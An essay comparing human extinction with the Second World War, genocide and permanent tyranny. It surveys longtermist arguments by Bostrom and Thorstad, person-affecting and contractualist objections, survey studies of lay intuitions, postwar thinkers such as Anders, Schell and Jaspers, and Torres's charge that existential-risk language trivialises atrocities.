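The death toll of the Second World War matters least among the uncertain inputs. Using 60 or 80 million instead of 70 million changes the top row to 138 or 104, and the other rows change in the same proportion. The forecast of future risk changes the result by a factor of hundreds or thousands.

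On this model, cutting this century's risk by some fraction is worth that fraction of v, the value of one century, whatever the initial risk. Halving the risk from 20 to 10 per cent is therefore worth the same as halving it from 2 to 1, a result Thorstad himself calls surprising. Even removing all of this century's risk is worth only one century, or about 140 Second World Wars, because the next century remains just as dangerous. Bostrom values a cut of one millionth of a percentage point at 100 million lives, but on this model it is worth 500 lives if the risk is 20 per cent.

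People who think that extinction is likely this century and that preventing it is astronomically valuable must therefore also believe that the danger will soon pass and then almost vanish. At a billion lives a century, an expected 10^16 lives would require an extinction risk of around one in ten million per century. Bostrom notes that humanity has survived natural risks for hundreds of thousands of years, which suggests that they are low. But that is only a few thousand centuries, far too short a record to establish odds of one in ten million, and he expects most of the danger to come from technology anyway. Thorstad argues that the time of perils hypothesis, which says that the risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level, is probably false. His argument doesn't require rejecting the total view, so a utilitarian cannot dismiss it as the product of a different moral theory.

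Extinction still matters on the pessimist's forecast, where losing the future is equivalent to hundreds of Second World Wars. But the figure of 143 million Second World Wars depends on a very optimistic forecast as well as a moral judgment.

### Whether people who never exist can lose anything

Every row of the table except the top one counts people who do not yet exist. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, raises the same issue on a very small scale with the example of a third child she could have had but never did. Few people think that parents who stop at two children have done anything comparable to killing a third, even if the child would have had a happy life. A person-affecting view easily explains this, because it holds that an outcome is worse only if it is worse for somebody who exists or will exist anyway, and the third child meets neither condition.

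Torres uses the same intuition against Bostrom in *A Harmful Idea*, which quotes the philosopher Peter Singer. Singer noticed that, under Bostrom's assumptions, the death of an existing person is no greater a loss than the failure to conceive a child whose life would have been as long and as good. Torres then imagines that Joey hides a bomb that will kill a million people in 1,000 years, while Suzy builds a device that will prevent a million people from being born at that date. If the lives would have contained the same happiness, the two acts are equally bad under a theory that counts only the sum of happiness.

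This is a strong objection to the claim that a death and a non-birth are equally bad. Bostrom could reply that deaths also bring grief and fear, which his assumption about the value of a life leaves out. But this explains only part of the difference. If everyone on Joey's list died instantly and had no friends, most people would still think he had acted much worse than Suzy. The case does not show that non-births count for nothing, however. If the loss of a happy life that nobody gets to live were a thousandth as bad as a death, the loss of Bostrom's 10^16 lives would still be as bad as the deaths in 143,000 Second World Wars.

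Contractualism gives a more principled reason for leaving them out altogether. The version that T. M. Scanlon developed says that an act is right if it is allowed by a principle that nobody could reasonably reject, and people can reject a principle only because of what it does to them. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns has applied this to extinction. She considers four possible reasons why it would be wrong:

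1. Millions of people would never be born.
2. Rational life and civilisation would be lost.
3. Existing people would suffer pain or death.
4. People would suffer psychological traumas.

She accepts only the reasons about pain, death and trauma. People who never exist cannot reject a principle, and the loss of civilisation is not a reason that any particular person has, except to the extent that living people suffer from it.

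Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, object to the assumption that merely possible people can have no claim to exist. They draw on late work by Parfit, who argued that existence can be good for a person without being better for that person than never existing. If so, contractualists could allow possible people some kind of claim, though a weaker one than existing people have. This would restore a reason against extinction that Finneron-Burns rules out, but not Bostrom's total, because contractualists compare claims one by one rather than adding them together.

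Person-affecting views have difficulties too. One is the non-identity problem, which Parfit also raised. A policy that ruins the climate for people in 2300 will also change who meets whom and when they have children, so the people alive in 2300 would never have existed under a better policy. If their lives are worth living, the policy has made none of them worse off, and it is hard to explain what is wrong with it on a strict person-affecting view. Another difficulty is that most people think it would be wrong to create a child who would suffer without relief from birth to death, although this child too would not otherwise have existed. If the child's misery counts against creating it, defenders of the view need to explain why another child's happiness would not count in favour of creating that child.

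Some philosophers resolve that tension in the opposite direction from Parfit. As Roberts describes the antinatalist position, extinction would be obligatory and survival wrong, even if the additional people would be happy and would make nobody else's life worse. Torres discusses another argument that being extinct would be good, based on past atrocities. Perhaps no amount of happiness elsewhere can make up for a genocide. If humanity continues, it will probably commit more genocides, so it would be better for there to be no people. In this argument, as in Bostrom's, extinction matters mostly because of what it prevents, but here the prevention is good. Torres finds it plausible that some suffering cannot be outweighed but still does not call extinction good.

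Someone can believe that later happiness never compensates the victims of a genocide and still reject the antinatalist's conclusion that their suffering makes it bad for everyone else to exist. The victims have a complaint against their murderers, but it doesn't follow that they have one against people living peacefully three centuries later.

### Humanity's continuation

Some reasons to care about humanity being extinct do not depend on counting the unborn. Johann Frick and Finneron-Burns, both of whom Beard and Kaczmarek criticise, agree that the missing happy lives do not make extinction wrong. But Frick thinks that humanity has value for its own sake, much as people value a species or a language for more than the number of its members or speakers. That gives people a reason to ensure that humanity survives, but not to make it as large as possible.

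Samuel Scheffler starts from what living people care about. He imagines that everyone alive will have a normal lifespan but that humanity has become infertile. He thinks much of what people do would then come to seem pointless, including medical research that would take decades to produce results and the maintenance of traditions that nobody will inherit. If he is right, much of the value in people's present lives depends on other people living after them.

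Both accounts are compatible with Parfit's view that the step from 99 per cent to everyone is special, and neither requires us to equate Joey with Suzy. They also make the size of the future much less important. If the value lies in humanity as a whole, it is lost once, whether humanity would have lasted for four more centuries or ten million. Frick does not say how many Second World Wars that loss would equal. Some readers will consider this a defect, because governments have to choose between reducing different risks. But the table's precise figures don't help much with that choice either if its rows differ by a factor of a million.

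Scheffler's account is limited in a different way, because it explains only why extinction would be bad for people who know that it is coming. If a disaster killed everyone instantly and without warning, nobody would be left to feel that their projects had become pointless. He could answer that the projects would still have failed, as a novelist's work is wasted if the manuscript burns before anyone reads it. That seems plausible for projects that aim at the next few generations, but few people have projects that depend on what happens in a million years.

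### Small claims and large numbers

Curran (2025) argues in *Longtermism and aggregation* that even if reducing long-term risks would do the most good, it does not follow that we ought to reduce them. She grants almost everything the further-loss side wants, and assumes that future people have the same claims on us as living people.

Curran's simplest example is a driverless train heading towards an unconscious man. A bystander can stop it, but doing so will make all the passengers late. The bystander should stop the train however many passengers there are. If the harms of lateness simply added up, then with enough passengers the bystander ought to let the train run the man over. Curran concludes that a large number of trivial complaints should not outweigh one person's complaint against dying.

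She then applies this to risk. Arthur, a philanthropist, can pay for treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients, or he can fund research on AI security, which would lower the risk of a fatal catastrophe in a country of 100 million people from one in a million to five in ten million. The research saves 50 lives in expectation and the treatment saves ten. But each patient gains almost a whole life, while each inhabitant gains a one in two million chance of avoiding death. If Arthur compares people one at a time, he should treat the patients.

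A defender of the research might say that Arthur should think about the people who would actually die, whoever they turn out to be, instead of the tiny stake that each inhabitant has in advance. Curran considers this reply in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), which Thorstad co-edited. Curran imagines 100 million people who each have a 0.005 per cent risk of a fatal disease. If their risks are independent, about 5,000 of them will die without a preventive pill, and those 5,000 have very strong claims to it. In a catastrophe, the risks are linked. Either everyone dies or nobody does, so there is no likely outcome in which the intervention saves 5,000 people, and each person still has a claim only to a tiny reduction in risk.

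One objection is that this would forbid many sensible policies. Curran describes a volcano with a 0.05 per cent chance of erupting and killing a city of ten million. An engineering project could protect the city, but the same money could save one dying patient, Donald. It would be absurd for a government always to choose Donald. Curran replies that governments should assess whole programmes of disaster prevention. Volcanoes, floods and earthquakes happen often enough that a long-running programme will almost certainly save somebody, and the people it saves have strong claims.

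Her reply works for volcanoes, but its force against preventing extinction depends on the numbers. If the risk this century is 20 per cent and a programme could remove most of it, everyone now alive has a substantial claim to that programme, and Curran's argument does little against it. Her argument is strongest against the very small reductions in risk that make Bostrom's calculation so striking. Preventing a war that would certainly kill 70 million people answers 70 million strong claims, whereas cutting the risk of extinction by one millionth of a percentage point gives each person, present or future, one chance in a hundred million of benefiting. The tiny cut is worth more by Bostrom's calculation, but Curran would prevent the war.

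*Does longtermism depend on questionable forms of aggregation?* (2022) also examines what happens if claims cannot be added together, and it too focuses on the probability that an intervention will make a difference. This does not change the ranking of the outcomes themselves. Curran explicitly sets aside the view that small harms can never add up to something worse than a large one. In her view, an extinction that actually happened would still be worse than the Second World War, since it would involve over a hundred times as many deaths, and deaths are comparable with one another. She rejects the inference from "this would be the worst outcome" to "any reduction in its probability comes first".

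### How people rank extinction when asked

Parfit guessed that most people would disagree with him, and psychologists have since tested this. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked 1,251 British participants to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. They used 80 per cent instead of Parfit's 99 to make recovery more plausible. Participants who ranked no catastrophe first and extinction last then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third.

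The researchers randomly assigned people to one of five versions. The control version gave only the outcomes. In the second, the victims were zebras. In the third, the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them. In the fourth, the researchers reminded participants to think about long-term consequences and told them that humanity could recover from anything short of extinction. In the fifth, the utopia version, they told participants that a surviving humanity would enjoy a very long future without war, crime or sadness. The researchers then repeated the experiment with 855 Americans, and ran the control and utopia versions with 196 Oxford students and 71 people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause.

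The table shows the percentage who agreed with Parfit that the step to extinction was the greater difference:

| Version | British | American | Oxford students | Committed to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 23 | 19 | 37 | 86 |
| Zebras | 44 | 35 | not asked | not asked |
| Sterilisation | 47 | 29 | not asked | not asked |
| Long-term reminder | 50 | 39 | not asked | not asked |
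| Utopia | 77 | 67 | 77 | 95 |

Parfit was right about what most people believe. Schubert and colleagues conclude that participants focus on the immediate victims and neglect the long-term consequences. Results from the zebra version support the conclusion about immediate victims, as do results from the sterilisation version in the British sample. The effect of sterilisation narrowly missed statistical significance among Americans. People who scored higher on a test of cognitive reflection were also more likely to agree with Parfit's own view.

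These percentages leave out everyone who gave a different initial ranking. That was only 17 per cent of the British control group but 34 per cent of the Oxford students, so the 37 per cent who agreed with Parfit were about a quarter of all the Oxford students. The utopia version also changes several things at once. Participants are told that the future will be excellent, that recovery from the smaller catastrophe is guaranteed, and that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture. Someone who agreed with Frick about the value of humanity would have as much reason to change their answer as someone counting future happy lives.

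The reminder is more revealing because it leaves open how good the future will be. With it, about half of the British participants and most of the Americans still thought that the first 80 per cent of deaths made the greater difference. They may have doubted that the future would be good. In a separate American study by the same researchers, people on average expected it to be only slightly better than the present. Or they may have considered Parfit's view and rejected it.

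In a later set of studies, *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (2026), Coleman, Caviola and colleagues asked how much priority extinction should have, rather than repeating the three-outcome task. Across two American samples and one Chinese sample, 66 to 70 per cent of participants thought extinction within about a century would be bad, 21 to 27 per cent called it neither good nor bad, and 7 to 9 per cent called it good. Americans most strongly supported three reasons for thinking it bad: the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations and the pain of those who would die.

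When Coleman and colleagues asked 185 Americans about extinction on its own, 63 per cent agreed that reducing the risk should be society's highest priority. Another 251 ranked it against seven other issues, and on average it came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. Yet the median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5 per cent. Counting only people now alive, the expected death toll is about six times that of the Second World War. In the first group, 92 per cent thought that some action could lower the risk at least slightly, though participants might reasonably have doubted that governments could do much about it.

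Coleman and colleagues also gave some participants 10 to 15 minutes of training in how to multiply the probability of a disaster by the harm it would do. Most passed the practice questions. The training lowered their median estimate of the chance of extinction from 12 to 5 per cent but did not change the priority they gave to preventing it.

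## Genocide, permanent tyranny and extinction compared since 1945

People were comparing human extinction with Nazi crimes long before anyone spoke of "existential risk", a term Bostrom defined in 2002. Beard and Torres date the research field to the same decade. Günther Anders compared the death camps with the hydrogen bomb in 1956, though not to show the scale of extinction.

Anders was a German-Jewish philosopher who fled the Nazis in 1933. He was in the United States in 1945 when he learned of the genocide and the atomic bombings. In *Reflections on the H Bomb*, he divided history into three chapters. In the first, all men are mortal. The camps, where nobody died a natural death, began the second, in which all men are "exterminable". The bomb began the third, in which mankind as a whole is exterminable. He thought this last change affected the past as well as the future, because if no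 one survived to remember anything, it would be as though nothing had ever happened.

He also denied that deaths can be added together, since each one is unique. Anyone who accepts this has to reject Bostrom's sums. Anders was comparing causes. He thought that whatever had made the camps possible could also make extinction possible.

Anders gave two reasons why people can take part in enormous crimes. First, modern killing is divided into so many small jobs that nobody doing one feels responsible for the result. Second, people can now do things whose effects they cannot fully imagine. Someone can mourn one victim or repent of one murder, but not a million. An enormous crime is therefore easier to commit than a small one, because the feelings that would normally hold people back never arise. He thought the Nazi exterminations were possible "precisely because they were monstrous", and that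 the same would be true of a nuclear war.

Blätter für deutsche und internationale Politik (2025), a German monthly, credits Anders with the idea that Hiroshima belongs beside Auschwitz and the Gulag as a symbol of the century's crimes. In *Auschwitz and Hiroshima*, the historian Enzo Traverso sympathises with Anders but raises several objections. Anders wrote that industrial killing no longer needs hatred, but Traverso replies that the Holocaust could not have happened without hatred of Jews, and that many of the killers were fanatics. He argues that the bombing of Hiroshima had a political purpose and did not express a wish to exterminate the Japanese, and that many of the scientists who built the bomb did so because they feared Germany would build one first. He also warns that if technology drives history, holding anybody responsible for either crime becomes pointless.

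He still thinks Anders was right about part of the process. Antisemitism alone could not have killed six million people across a continent. The killing also required hundreds of thousands of people doing routine work, including the railway officials who kept the trains to Auschwitz running.

This defence works for the railways but not for the whole Holocaust. About a third of its Jewish victims died in mass shootings and related massacres, many of them killed by men standing a few metres away. Those killers did not need distance or a division of labour to overcome their scruples, so the Holocaust is weaker evidence for Anders's theory than he believed. The theory is better suited to nuclear war, in which the people who launch the missiles never see a victim.

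### Schell on genocide as a small extinction

In *The Fate of the Earth*, the American journalist Jonathan Schell (1982) asked what extinction would destroy besides the lives of everyone on Earth. He imagined a nuclear war with a few million survivors, who might one day repopulate the planet. Then he imagined a substance that sterilises everyone but does no other harm, so that the species would die out without anyone's life being shortened. Schell concluded that extinction involves a second loss, the cancellation of all future generations, which he thought was in a sense even greater than the deaths. Parfit published his version of this argument two years later.

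Schell called genocide, above all Hitler's attempt to destroy the Jews, history's "closest thing to a precursor" of extinction. He based the comparison on who is left to respond, not on the number of victims. When a murderer kills one person, others can mourn the victim and punish or forgive the killer. When a whole people is destroyed, most of those who would have responded are dead too, and extinction would leave nobody. Schell also saw genocide as an attack on what one generation hands on to the next, so he classed both genocide and extinction as crimes against the future.

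This explains what is distinctive about genocide better than a death toll does. It also exposes a limit to the comparison. After 1945 there were survivors to testify, courts to try some of the perpetrators and historians to record what had happened. Schell accepted this difference and said that extinction would always be without precedent. He drew the modest lesson that huge crimes can happen even though people consider them unthinkable. The Holocaust is sufficient evidence for that, but we cannot infer from it how likely the next such crime is.

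In 1983 the philosopher John Somerville founded an organisation against "nuclear omnicide", a word that extends "genocide" to the killing of everyone.

Schell went much further elsewhere in the book, arguing that the stake in extinction is, "humanly speaking, infinite", and that a fraction of infinity is still infinity. He concluded that we should treat a possible extinction as though it were certain. But if every probability of extinction is equally bad, reducing the risk from one in two to one in a billion achieves nothing. Disarmament would carry some risk of extinction too, for instance if one side secretly rearmed, so we can't even use an infinite stake to decide whether to disarm.

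### The intent to exterminate and the threat to retaliate

Robert Jay Lifton, a psychiatrist who had studied Nazi doctors, and the sociologist Eric Markusen extended the comparison to the people who designed nuclear weapons and planned their use. According to Publishers Weekly's review of their 1990 book, *The Genocidal Mentality*, they argued that leading German doctors had become managers of mass killing and that leading American and Soviet physicists were now coldly planning annihilation. In a January 1991 letter to The New York Review of Books, Lifton wrote that in both cases professionals replace conscience with conscientiousness and feel little connection with the result of their work.

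Kirkus Reviews called the analogy in *The Genocidal Mentality* overblown, despite the book's many caveats. The main objection is about intent. Ian Buruma, replying to Lifton in the same issue, pointed out that many Nazi doctors in the death camps believed that killing Jews was necessary for racial hygiene. He knew of no evidence that any nuclear scientist thought killing Russians was good in itself. *The Counterculture's New Mind*, a review in First Things, made the similar point that the doctors took part in a horrible regime's crimes, whereas the scientists were trying to deter such a regime from aggression.

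Lifton answered that he and Markusen did not equate the two cases, and that intent was unclear in both. Strategists who said they only wanted to prevent war also talked about American superiority, and deterrence required detailed plans for using nuclear weapons. He said historians generally agreed that the Nazis did not decide to kill all the Jews until 1941, but still argued about what had led to that decision.

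Buruma rightly called this last point a red herring, because uncertainty about when the Nazis decided to kill every Jew does not make it uncertain that they wanted their victims dead. Lifton also appealed to the 1948 United Nations Genocide Convention, but it defines genocide by the intent to destroy a group as such, which supports Buruma's argument more than Lifton's.

Schell had already given a better answer. He argued that a threat prevents war only if the other side believes it, so a government that relies on deterrence has to be ready to carry it out, even though retaliation would be pointless once the war it was meant to prevent had begun. On this account, the government does intend to kill a whole people, but only under certain conditions, which it hopes will never arise. Similarly, a man who rigs his house to blow up the street if anyone breaks in doesn't want to kill his neighbours,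 but he still puts them in danger, and they have a complaint against him.

The difference in intent matters a great deal when we judge the people involved, and it also weakens *The Genocidal Mentality* as a comparison of causes. Professional detachment helped the Nazis carry out killings that their leaders wanted. The designers of American and Soviet weapons had no such decision to carry out, so their detachment tells us little about how likely a nuclear war was. Hans Bethe, a physicist who had worked on the Manhattan Project, wrote in a 1990 review of the book that politics was probably the most important motive. Scientists had raced to beat Germany to the atomic bomb and later feared a Russian hydrogen bomb. He concluded that psychological analysis could not solve the political problem of avoiding nuclear war. Detachment might still matter if a leader ordered a launch in error or panic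 and well-trained staff obeyed, but that danger bears little resemblance to the Holocaust.

### Surrender or the risk of extinction

Another of Buruma's reasons for resisting Lifton's conclusions was that if the democracies gave up their nuclear weapons, dictators who kept theirs could threaten them with impunity. This raises the question of how extinction compares with permanent tyranny, as well as with genocide.

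The German philosopher Karl Jaspers asked this question in *The Future of Mankind* (1958). He thought the bomb could end human life and totalitarian rule could end the kind of life worth living. Because he believed freedom was worth more than mere existence, he concluded that all life "can be staked and sacrificed" for a life worth living, in a passage that Schell quotes.

Schell replied that Jaspers had applied to humanity a rule that makes sense only for individuals. Socrates accepted death rather than betray his conscience, but he sacrificed only himself, and he believed he was serving Athens. Humanity as a whole cannot sacrifice itself for others because there are no others. In practice, one or two governments would be risking the lives of everybody, including people in neutral countries and generations not yet born. Schell called this "aggression by a few against all".

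That is a strong objection to talk of sacrifice, but it does not show that extinction is the worse outcome. People in neutral countries and their descendants would also have to live under a worldwide tyranny, and a government might accept some risk of extinction to spare them that.

Bertrand Russell and Sidney Hook argued about the choice in The New Leader, an American magazine, in the same year. Russell, who with Albert Einstein and others had warned in 1955 that hydrogen bombs might end the human race, preferred a communist victory to a nuclear war if it came to that. Communist rule would be terrible, but tyrannies soften or fall, whereas extinction is final. Hook, an American philosopher and former Marxist, thought survival was not worth any price. He also denied that the West faced such a choice. Soviet leaders wanted to survive, so they would not attack an opponent who was prepared to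 fight, and a West that refused to surrender had the best chance of avoiding both disasters. (A decade earlier, Russell himself had favoured threatening the Soviet Union with war.)

Much of this disagreement is about facts, and a simple calculation shows which ones matter. Suppose that surrender would certainly bring a worldwide tyranny, while resistance would preserve freedom but add some risk of extinction. Suppose also that life under the tyranny is neither good nor bad overall, and that history afterwards resumes as if the tyranny had never happened. If we add up the value of each century, resistance is better as long as the added risk is smaller than the share of the future's value that the tyranny would remove. That share depends on how long the tyranny lasts and how long humanity can otherwise expect to survive. To estimate humanity's survival time, the table uses the same two levels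 of background risk as the earlier application of Thorstad's model.

| Length of the tyranny | Share of the future lost if extinction risk is 20% a century | Share lost if it is 0.1% a century |
|---|---|---|
| One century | 20% | 0.1% |
| Ten centuries | 89% | 1% |
| For ever | 100% | 100% |

If the tyranny lasts a century and humanity's prospects are otherwise good, which is Russell's case, avoiding it does not justify even a 1 per cent risk of extinction. If the tyranny is permanent, almost any risk short of certainty is worth taking, which is close to what Jaspers believed. Hook's main argument, that being ready to fight keeps the risk of war low, would not change the numbers in the table, but it would make the risk more likely to fall below them.

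The sum leaves out Schell's objection that the people running the risk have no right to impose it on everyone else. It also wrongly assumes that surrender would have been safe. In 1969 the Soviet Union and China, which both had nuclear weapons, fought on their common border.

### Caplan on tyranny without rivals

Soviet rule ended in 1991, which seems to support Russell. But the Soviet Union had rivals, and a communist state that ruled the whole world would have had none. In *The Totalitarian Threat*, a chapter of the 2008 essay collection that Bostrom and Ćirković edited, the economist Bryan Caplan considered how much difference rivals make.

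Caplan observed that totalitarian regimes had rarely fallen to revolts by their subjects. Nazi Germany fell because it lost a war. The Soviet Union and China softened after Stalin and Mao died, when new leaders believed in the system less completely, partly because they could see how much better people lived in freer countries. Under a world government, there would be no foreign armies to defeat the regime and no freer countries to compare it with. Technology could reduce the risk that a successor would soften the regime, for instance by extending a dictator's life or by screening future leaders for signs of dissent.

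He put the chance at 5 per cent that a totalitarian world government would emerge within the next thousand years and last at least another thousand. He raised this to 25 per cent if the world came to have only one country, and lowered it to 0.1 per cent if the number of countries did not fall. He admitted that these were guesses, but the 250-fold difference shows that he was worried about the world uniting under one government. He added that "perhaps an eternity of totalitarianism would be worse than extinction".

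A thousand years is far short of an eternity, and would be one millionth of a billion-year future. Caplan's figures therefore provide very little information about the outcome he thought might be worse than extinction.

### What a permanent Nazi victory would have required

In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord distinguishes three kinds of existential catastrophe: extinction, a collapse of civilisation from which humanity never recovers, and a dystopia from which it never escapes. Each would "destroy humanity's long-term potential", as his definition requires (quoted in Hear This Idea's *Thomas Moynihan on the History of Existential Risk*). In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), William MacAskill discusses value lock-in, an event after which one set of values prevails for an extremely long time. If those values are bad, the loss can be comparable to extinction because it can last just as long.

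On these definitions, a Nazi victory in the Second World War would not automatically have been an existential catastrophe. Bostrom had already classed a ten-year Reich as endurable. A worldwide Reich that nobody could ever overthrow would have qualified, and for that several things would have had to be true:

- Germany would have had to defeat or subdue the United States and the Soviet Union, and in the end its ally Japan, rather than just hold on to Europe.
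- The regime would have had to survive Hitler's death and every later succession.
- Its rulers would have had to keep believing in Nazism for centuries, with no enemy left to unite them.
- No revolt, civil war, economic failure or natural disaster could ever have ended their rule.

The best argument that this was possible starts with nuclear weapons. A Germany that built the bomb first and kept its monopoly could have destroyed any state that tried to arm against it. After that, none of the outside pressures Caplan described would have remained. North Korea's totalitarian state has passed from father to son twice and survived for more than seventy years, even with a rich and free country next door. Values can also outlast the rulers who imposed them. Confucianism, one of MacAskill's examples, shaped Chinese government for around two thousand years, through many changes of dynasty.

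The arguments that tyranny would not have become permanent seem stronger for the 1940s. Hitler was 56 when he died. He had named Hermann Göring as his successor, but in his last days he expelled both Göring and Heinrich Himmler from the party and chose an admiral instead. A victorious regime might have handled the succession better, but its leaders had long been rivals. Schell also observed that no totalitarian government had ever completely shaped its people's lives. Alexander Solzhenitsyn grew up in the Soviet Union but still drew on earlier centuries of Russian life, and many Chinese customs survived a sustained attack by the state.

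Permanence is also very hard to achieve. A world Reich with only a one in ten chance of falling in any century would have about a one in three chance of lasting a thousand years and a one in 38,000 chance of lasting ten thousand. An objection similar to Thorstad's against Bostrom applies here, since an eternal tyranny requires the risk of collapse to fall almost to zero.

But the table above suggests that permanence may be the wrong test. If the risk of extinction is 20 per cent a century, a thousand-year Reich would be almost as bad as an eternal one. It would take away 89 per cent of the value humanity could have expected, because humanity would probably be extinct before the tyranny ended.

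Recent arguments for lock-in rely on technology that nobody had in 1945. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that artificial general intelligence, AI able to do any intellectual work people can, could preserve a set of goals without error and enforce them for millions of years or longer. MacAskill argued in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that such systems could prevent the drift in institutions and rulers' aims that has always occurred before. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how such a regime might begin. Dictators have always needed soldiers and officials, who could refuse to obey, and AI that did their work would remove this check.

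An essay in Against the Current (2026) discusses whether the ideas of Anders, who wrote when computers were new, still apply today. One part of his theory needs revising. He feared people who do a small part of a terrible job without thinking about the whole, but a ruler with machines to do the job would not need those people.

These arguments rest on several assumptions. Copying a goal perfectly does not settle how to apply it in circumstances the founders never imagined, and the founders might fail to give the machines the goals they intended. A single ruler would also have to defeat everyone else who had similar machines. If the arguments are right, lock-in is more likely in the future than it was in the past, and a Nazi victory in the 1940s would still probably have been a temporary catastrophe, although the peoples the Nazis exterminated would have been lost permanently.

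### Whether life under tyranny is worth living

On the total view, permanent tyranny is worse than extinction only if the lives under it contain more bad than good. In that case, each further generation adds to the harm, and Caplan's suggestion that tyranny is perhaps worse is correct. If those lives are still worth living, extinction is worse because it replaces them with nothing.

On a person-affecting view, extinction in a catastrophe is usually worse than tyranny, because it kills everyone now alive. But many defenders of the view also believe that the misery of later generations counts against creating them. If so, a long enough tyranny could be worse than extinction on this view too.

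Most people who lived under Stalin or Hitler went on wanting to live. This is fair evidence that ordinary subjects of a totalitarian state have lives worth living in the minimal sense, though it is not evidence about the prisoners in the camps. When Jaspers said that totalitarianism destroys a life worth living, he used the phrase in a much more demanding sense, to mean a free life. He did not claim that everyone in the Soviet Union would be better off dead. A utilitarian could agree with him about the value of freedom and still rank extinction as worse.

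In a world ruled by the Nazis, some people would have had good lives and others terrible ones. The Nazis planned to expel, starve or enslave tens of millions of people in Eastern Europe. If they had carried out these plans and the forced labour had eventually ended, most people might eventually have been contented descendants of murderers. Ord could still call this an existential catastrophe, because humanity would have lost most of what it could have become. But on the total view, such a world would be better than extinction, and better the longer it lasted. Many people will find that conclusion repugnant, even though the descendants would have murdered nobody.

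## The charge that existential-risk language trivialises atrocities

Torres's charge that longtermists trivialise past atrocities, and so excuse themselves from worrying about new ones, appeared in several works in 2021, including a mini-book, *Were the Great Tragedies of History “Mere Ripples”?*, and the Current Affairs essay. The reasoning, put in order, is roughly this:

1. For a longtermist, what matters most is how much value the whole future contains.
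2. The future could contain an enormous number of people. Torres uses Bostrom's figure of 10^58 simulated minds and, as a low estimate, the 10^18 beings that the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill expect if nobody ever leaves the Earth.
3. The Second World War and the Holocaust killed tens of millions of people but left that future open.
4. So for a longtermist they hardly matter, and a later disaster of the same size would hardly matter either.
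5. Anyone who believes this has an excuse for not preventing the later disaster.

Torres sets 40 million civilian deaths in the Second World War against the low estimate of 10^18, and compares the two to a grain of sand and Mount Everest. The ratio is 25 billion to one. (That many grains of sand would fill two or three lorries, while no mountain is big enough for the comparison with 10^58.)

The fourth step is the doubtful one. Saying that the Holocaust "hardly matters" could mean that it matters much less than something else, or that it matters very little. The first three steps support only the first meaning, but the excuse in the fifth step depends on the second.

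Torres makes two complaints. The first is that phrases like "mere ripples" are disrespectful to the victims. The second is that longtermists give the victims' suffering too little importance, however politely they describe it. If Bostrom had written in 2002 that the Second World War killed some 70 million people and that extinction would be worse still, he would have avoided the first complaint without weakening his argument, but the second would still have applied.

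### A giant massacre and a small misstep

Torres's other main example comes from *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009), which discusses extinction, repeated collapse, a long plateau and a "posthuman" condition. Bostrom wrote that if a disaster broke down global civilisation without destroying humanity's prospects, it would be a potentially recoverable setback, "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind". The joke inverts Neil Armstrong's words on the Moon. It refers to an imagined future collapse, not a past event, but such a collapse would probably kill far more people than the Second World War did.

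In an Aeon essay excerpted in The Living Library's *Against longtermism*, Torres wrote that from Bostrom's perspective the worst atrocities in history become "almost imperceptible trivialities". The phrase is Torres's, though Bostrom's 2013 classification of risks does have a grade called "imperceptible". Bostrom puts genocide two grades higher, under "crushing".

Avital Balwit, then a researcher at Bostrom's institute, replied that Torres had left out Bostrom's next sentence, which says that perhaps we should "simply view both as unimaginably bad outcomes", meaning the collapse of civilisation and an existential catastrophe. On Balwit's reading, saying that extinction would be worse does not make the collapse less important. Torres answered that "unimaginably bad" does "virtually zero work" in Bostrom's theory, and that the theory relies on the ideas of existential risk and "maxipok", Bostrom's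 rule that people should maximise the probability of an acceptable outcome, meaning one without an existential catastrophe.

Balwit is right about the quotation, because someone who reads only the line about the massacre will think Bostrom is indifferent to the collapse of civilisation, and the next line shows that he isn't. But none of Bostrom's recommendations would change if he deleted the words "unimaginably bad", so Torres is right about the theory.

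But the same test also counts against Torres's complaint about wording. Bostrom could delete "mere ripples", which Torres quotes in the title of a mini-book, and "small misstep" without changing any of his recommendations. If a phrase matters only when the theory depends on it, neither of these matters. Anyone who treats them as evidence of Bostrom's attitude should also count "unimaginably bad" as evidence.

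The remaining complaint is that a pun about a massacre is in poor taste. This seems fair, and the sober sentence after the pun doesn't help much. The complaint is also fairly small, and a writer can accept it without changing their views about extinction.

### When a comparison belittles

In the forum discussion of *Were the Great Tragedies of History “Mere Ripples”?*, a reader called AlexHT replied that some things are bigger than others, and the smaller ones can still be bad. Balwit similarly argued that someone who calls one event a genocide and another a murder is not necessarily fine with murder.

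The logic is sound, but people can still use a true comparison to belittle an atrocity. Bosnian Serb forces murdered about 8,000 men and boys at Srebrenica in 1995. The Holocaust killed roughly 750 times as many people, and a historian can say so without offending anyone. A politician who told the survivors that Srebrenica was a ripple beside the Holocaust would be insulting them, even though his numbers were right. The historian is using Srebrenica to explain how large the Holocaust was, which works because everyone already knows that Srebrenica was terrible. The politician wants people to care less about Srebrenica.

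Bostrom has made both kinds of comparison. In 2013 he used the Holocaust as a measure of how bad things can get, describing a reader who thinks of it and tries to imagine something worse. In 2002 he was judging past disasters themselves, and he called them "mere ripples". He had a reason to discuss them, since his warning about habits learned from past disasters depends on humanity having recovered from them, but he could have made that point without the word "mere".

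The Srebrenica case also differs from Bostrom's in that the victims of Srebrenica and the Holocaust were all real people, while most of the loss in Bostrom's larger calculations falls on people who would never exist, many of whom would have been simulated. It is hard to hear that your family's murder was small compared with another people's murder, and it may be worse to hear that it was small compared with the non-existence of computer minds. Torres repeatedly contrasts these possible minds with "living, breathing, actual people". Writers on extinction can avoid the problem by starting with the 8.3 billion people it would kill.

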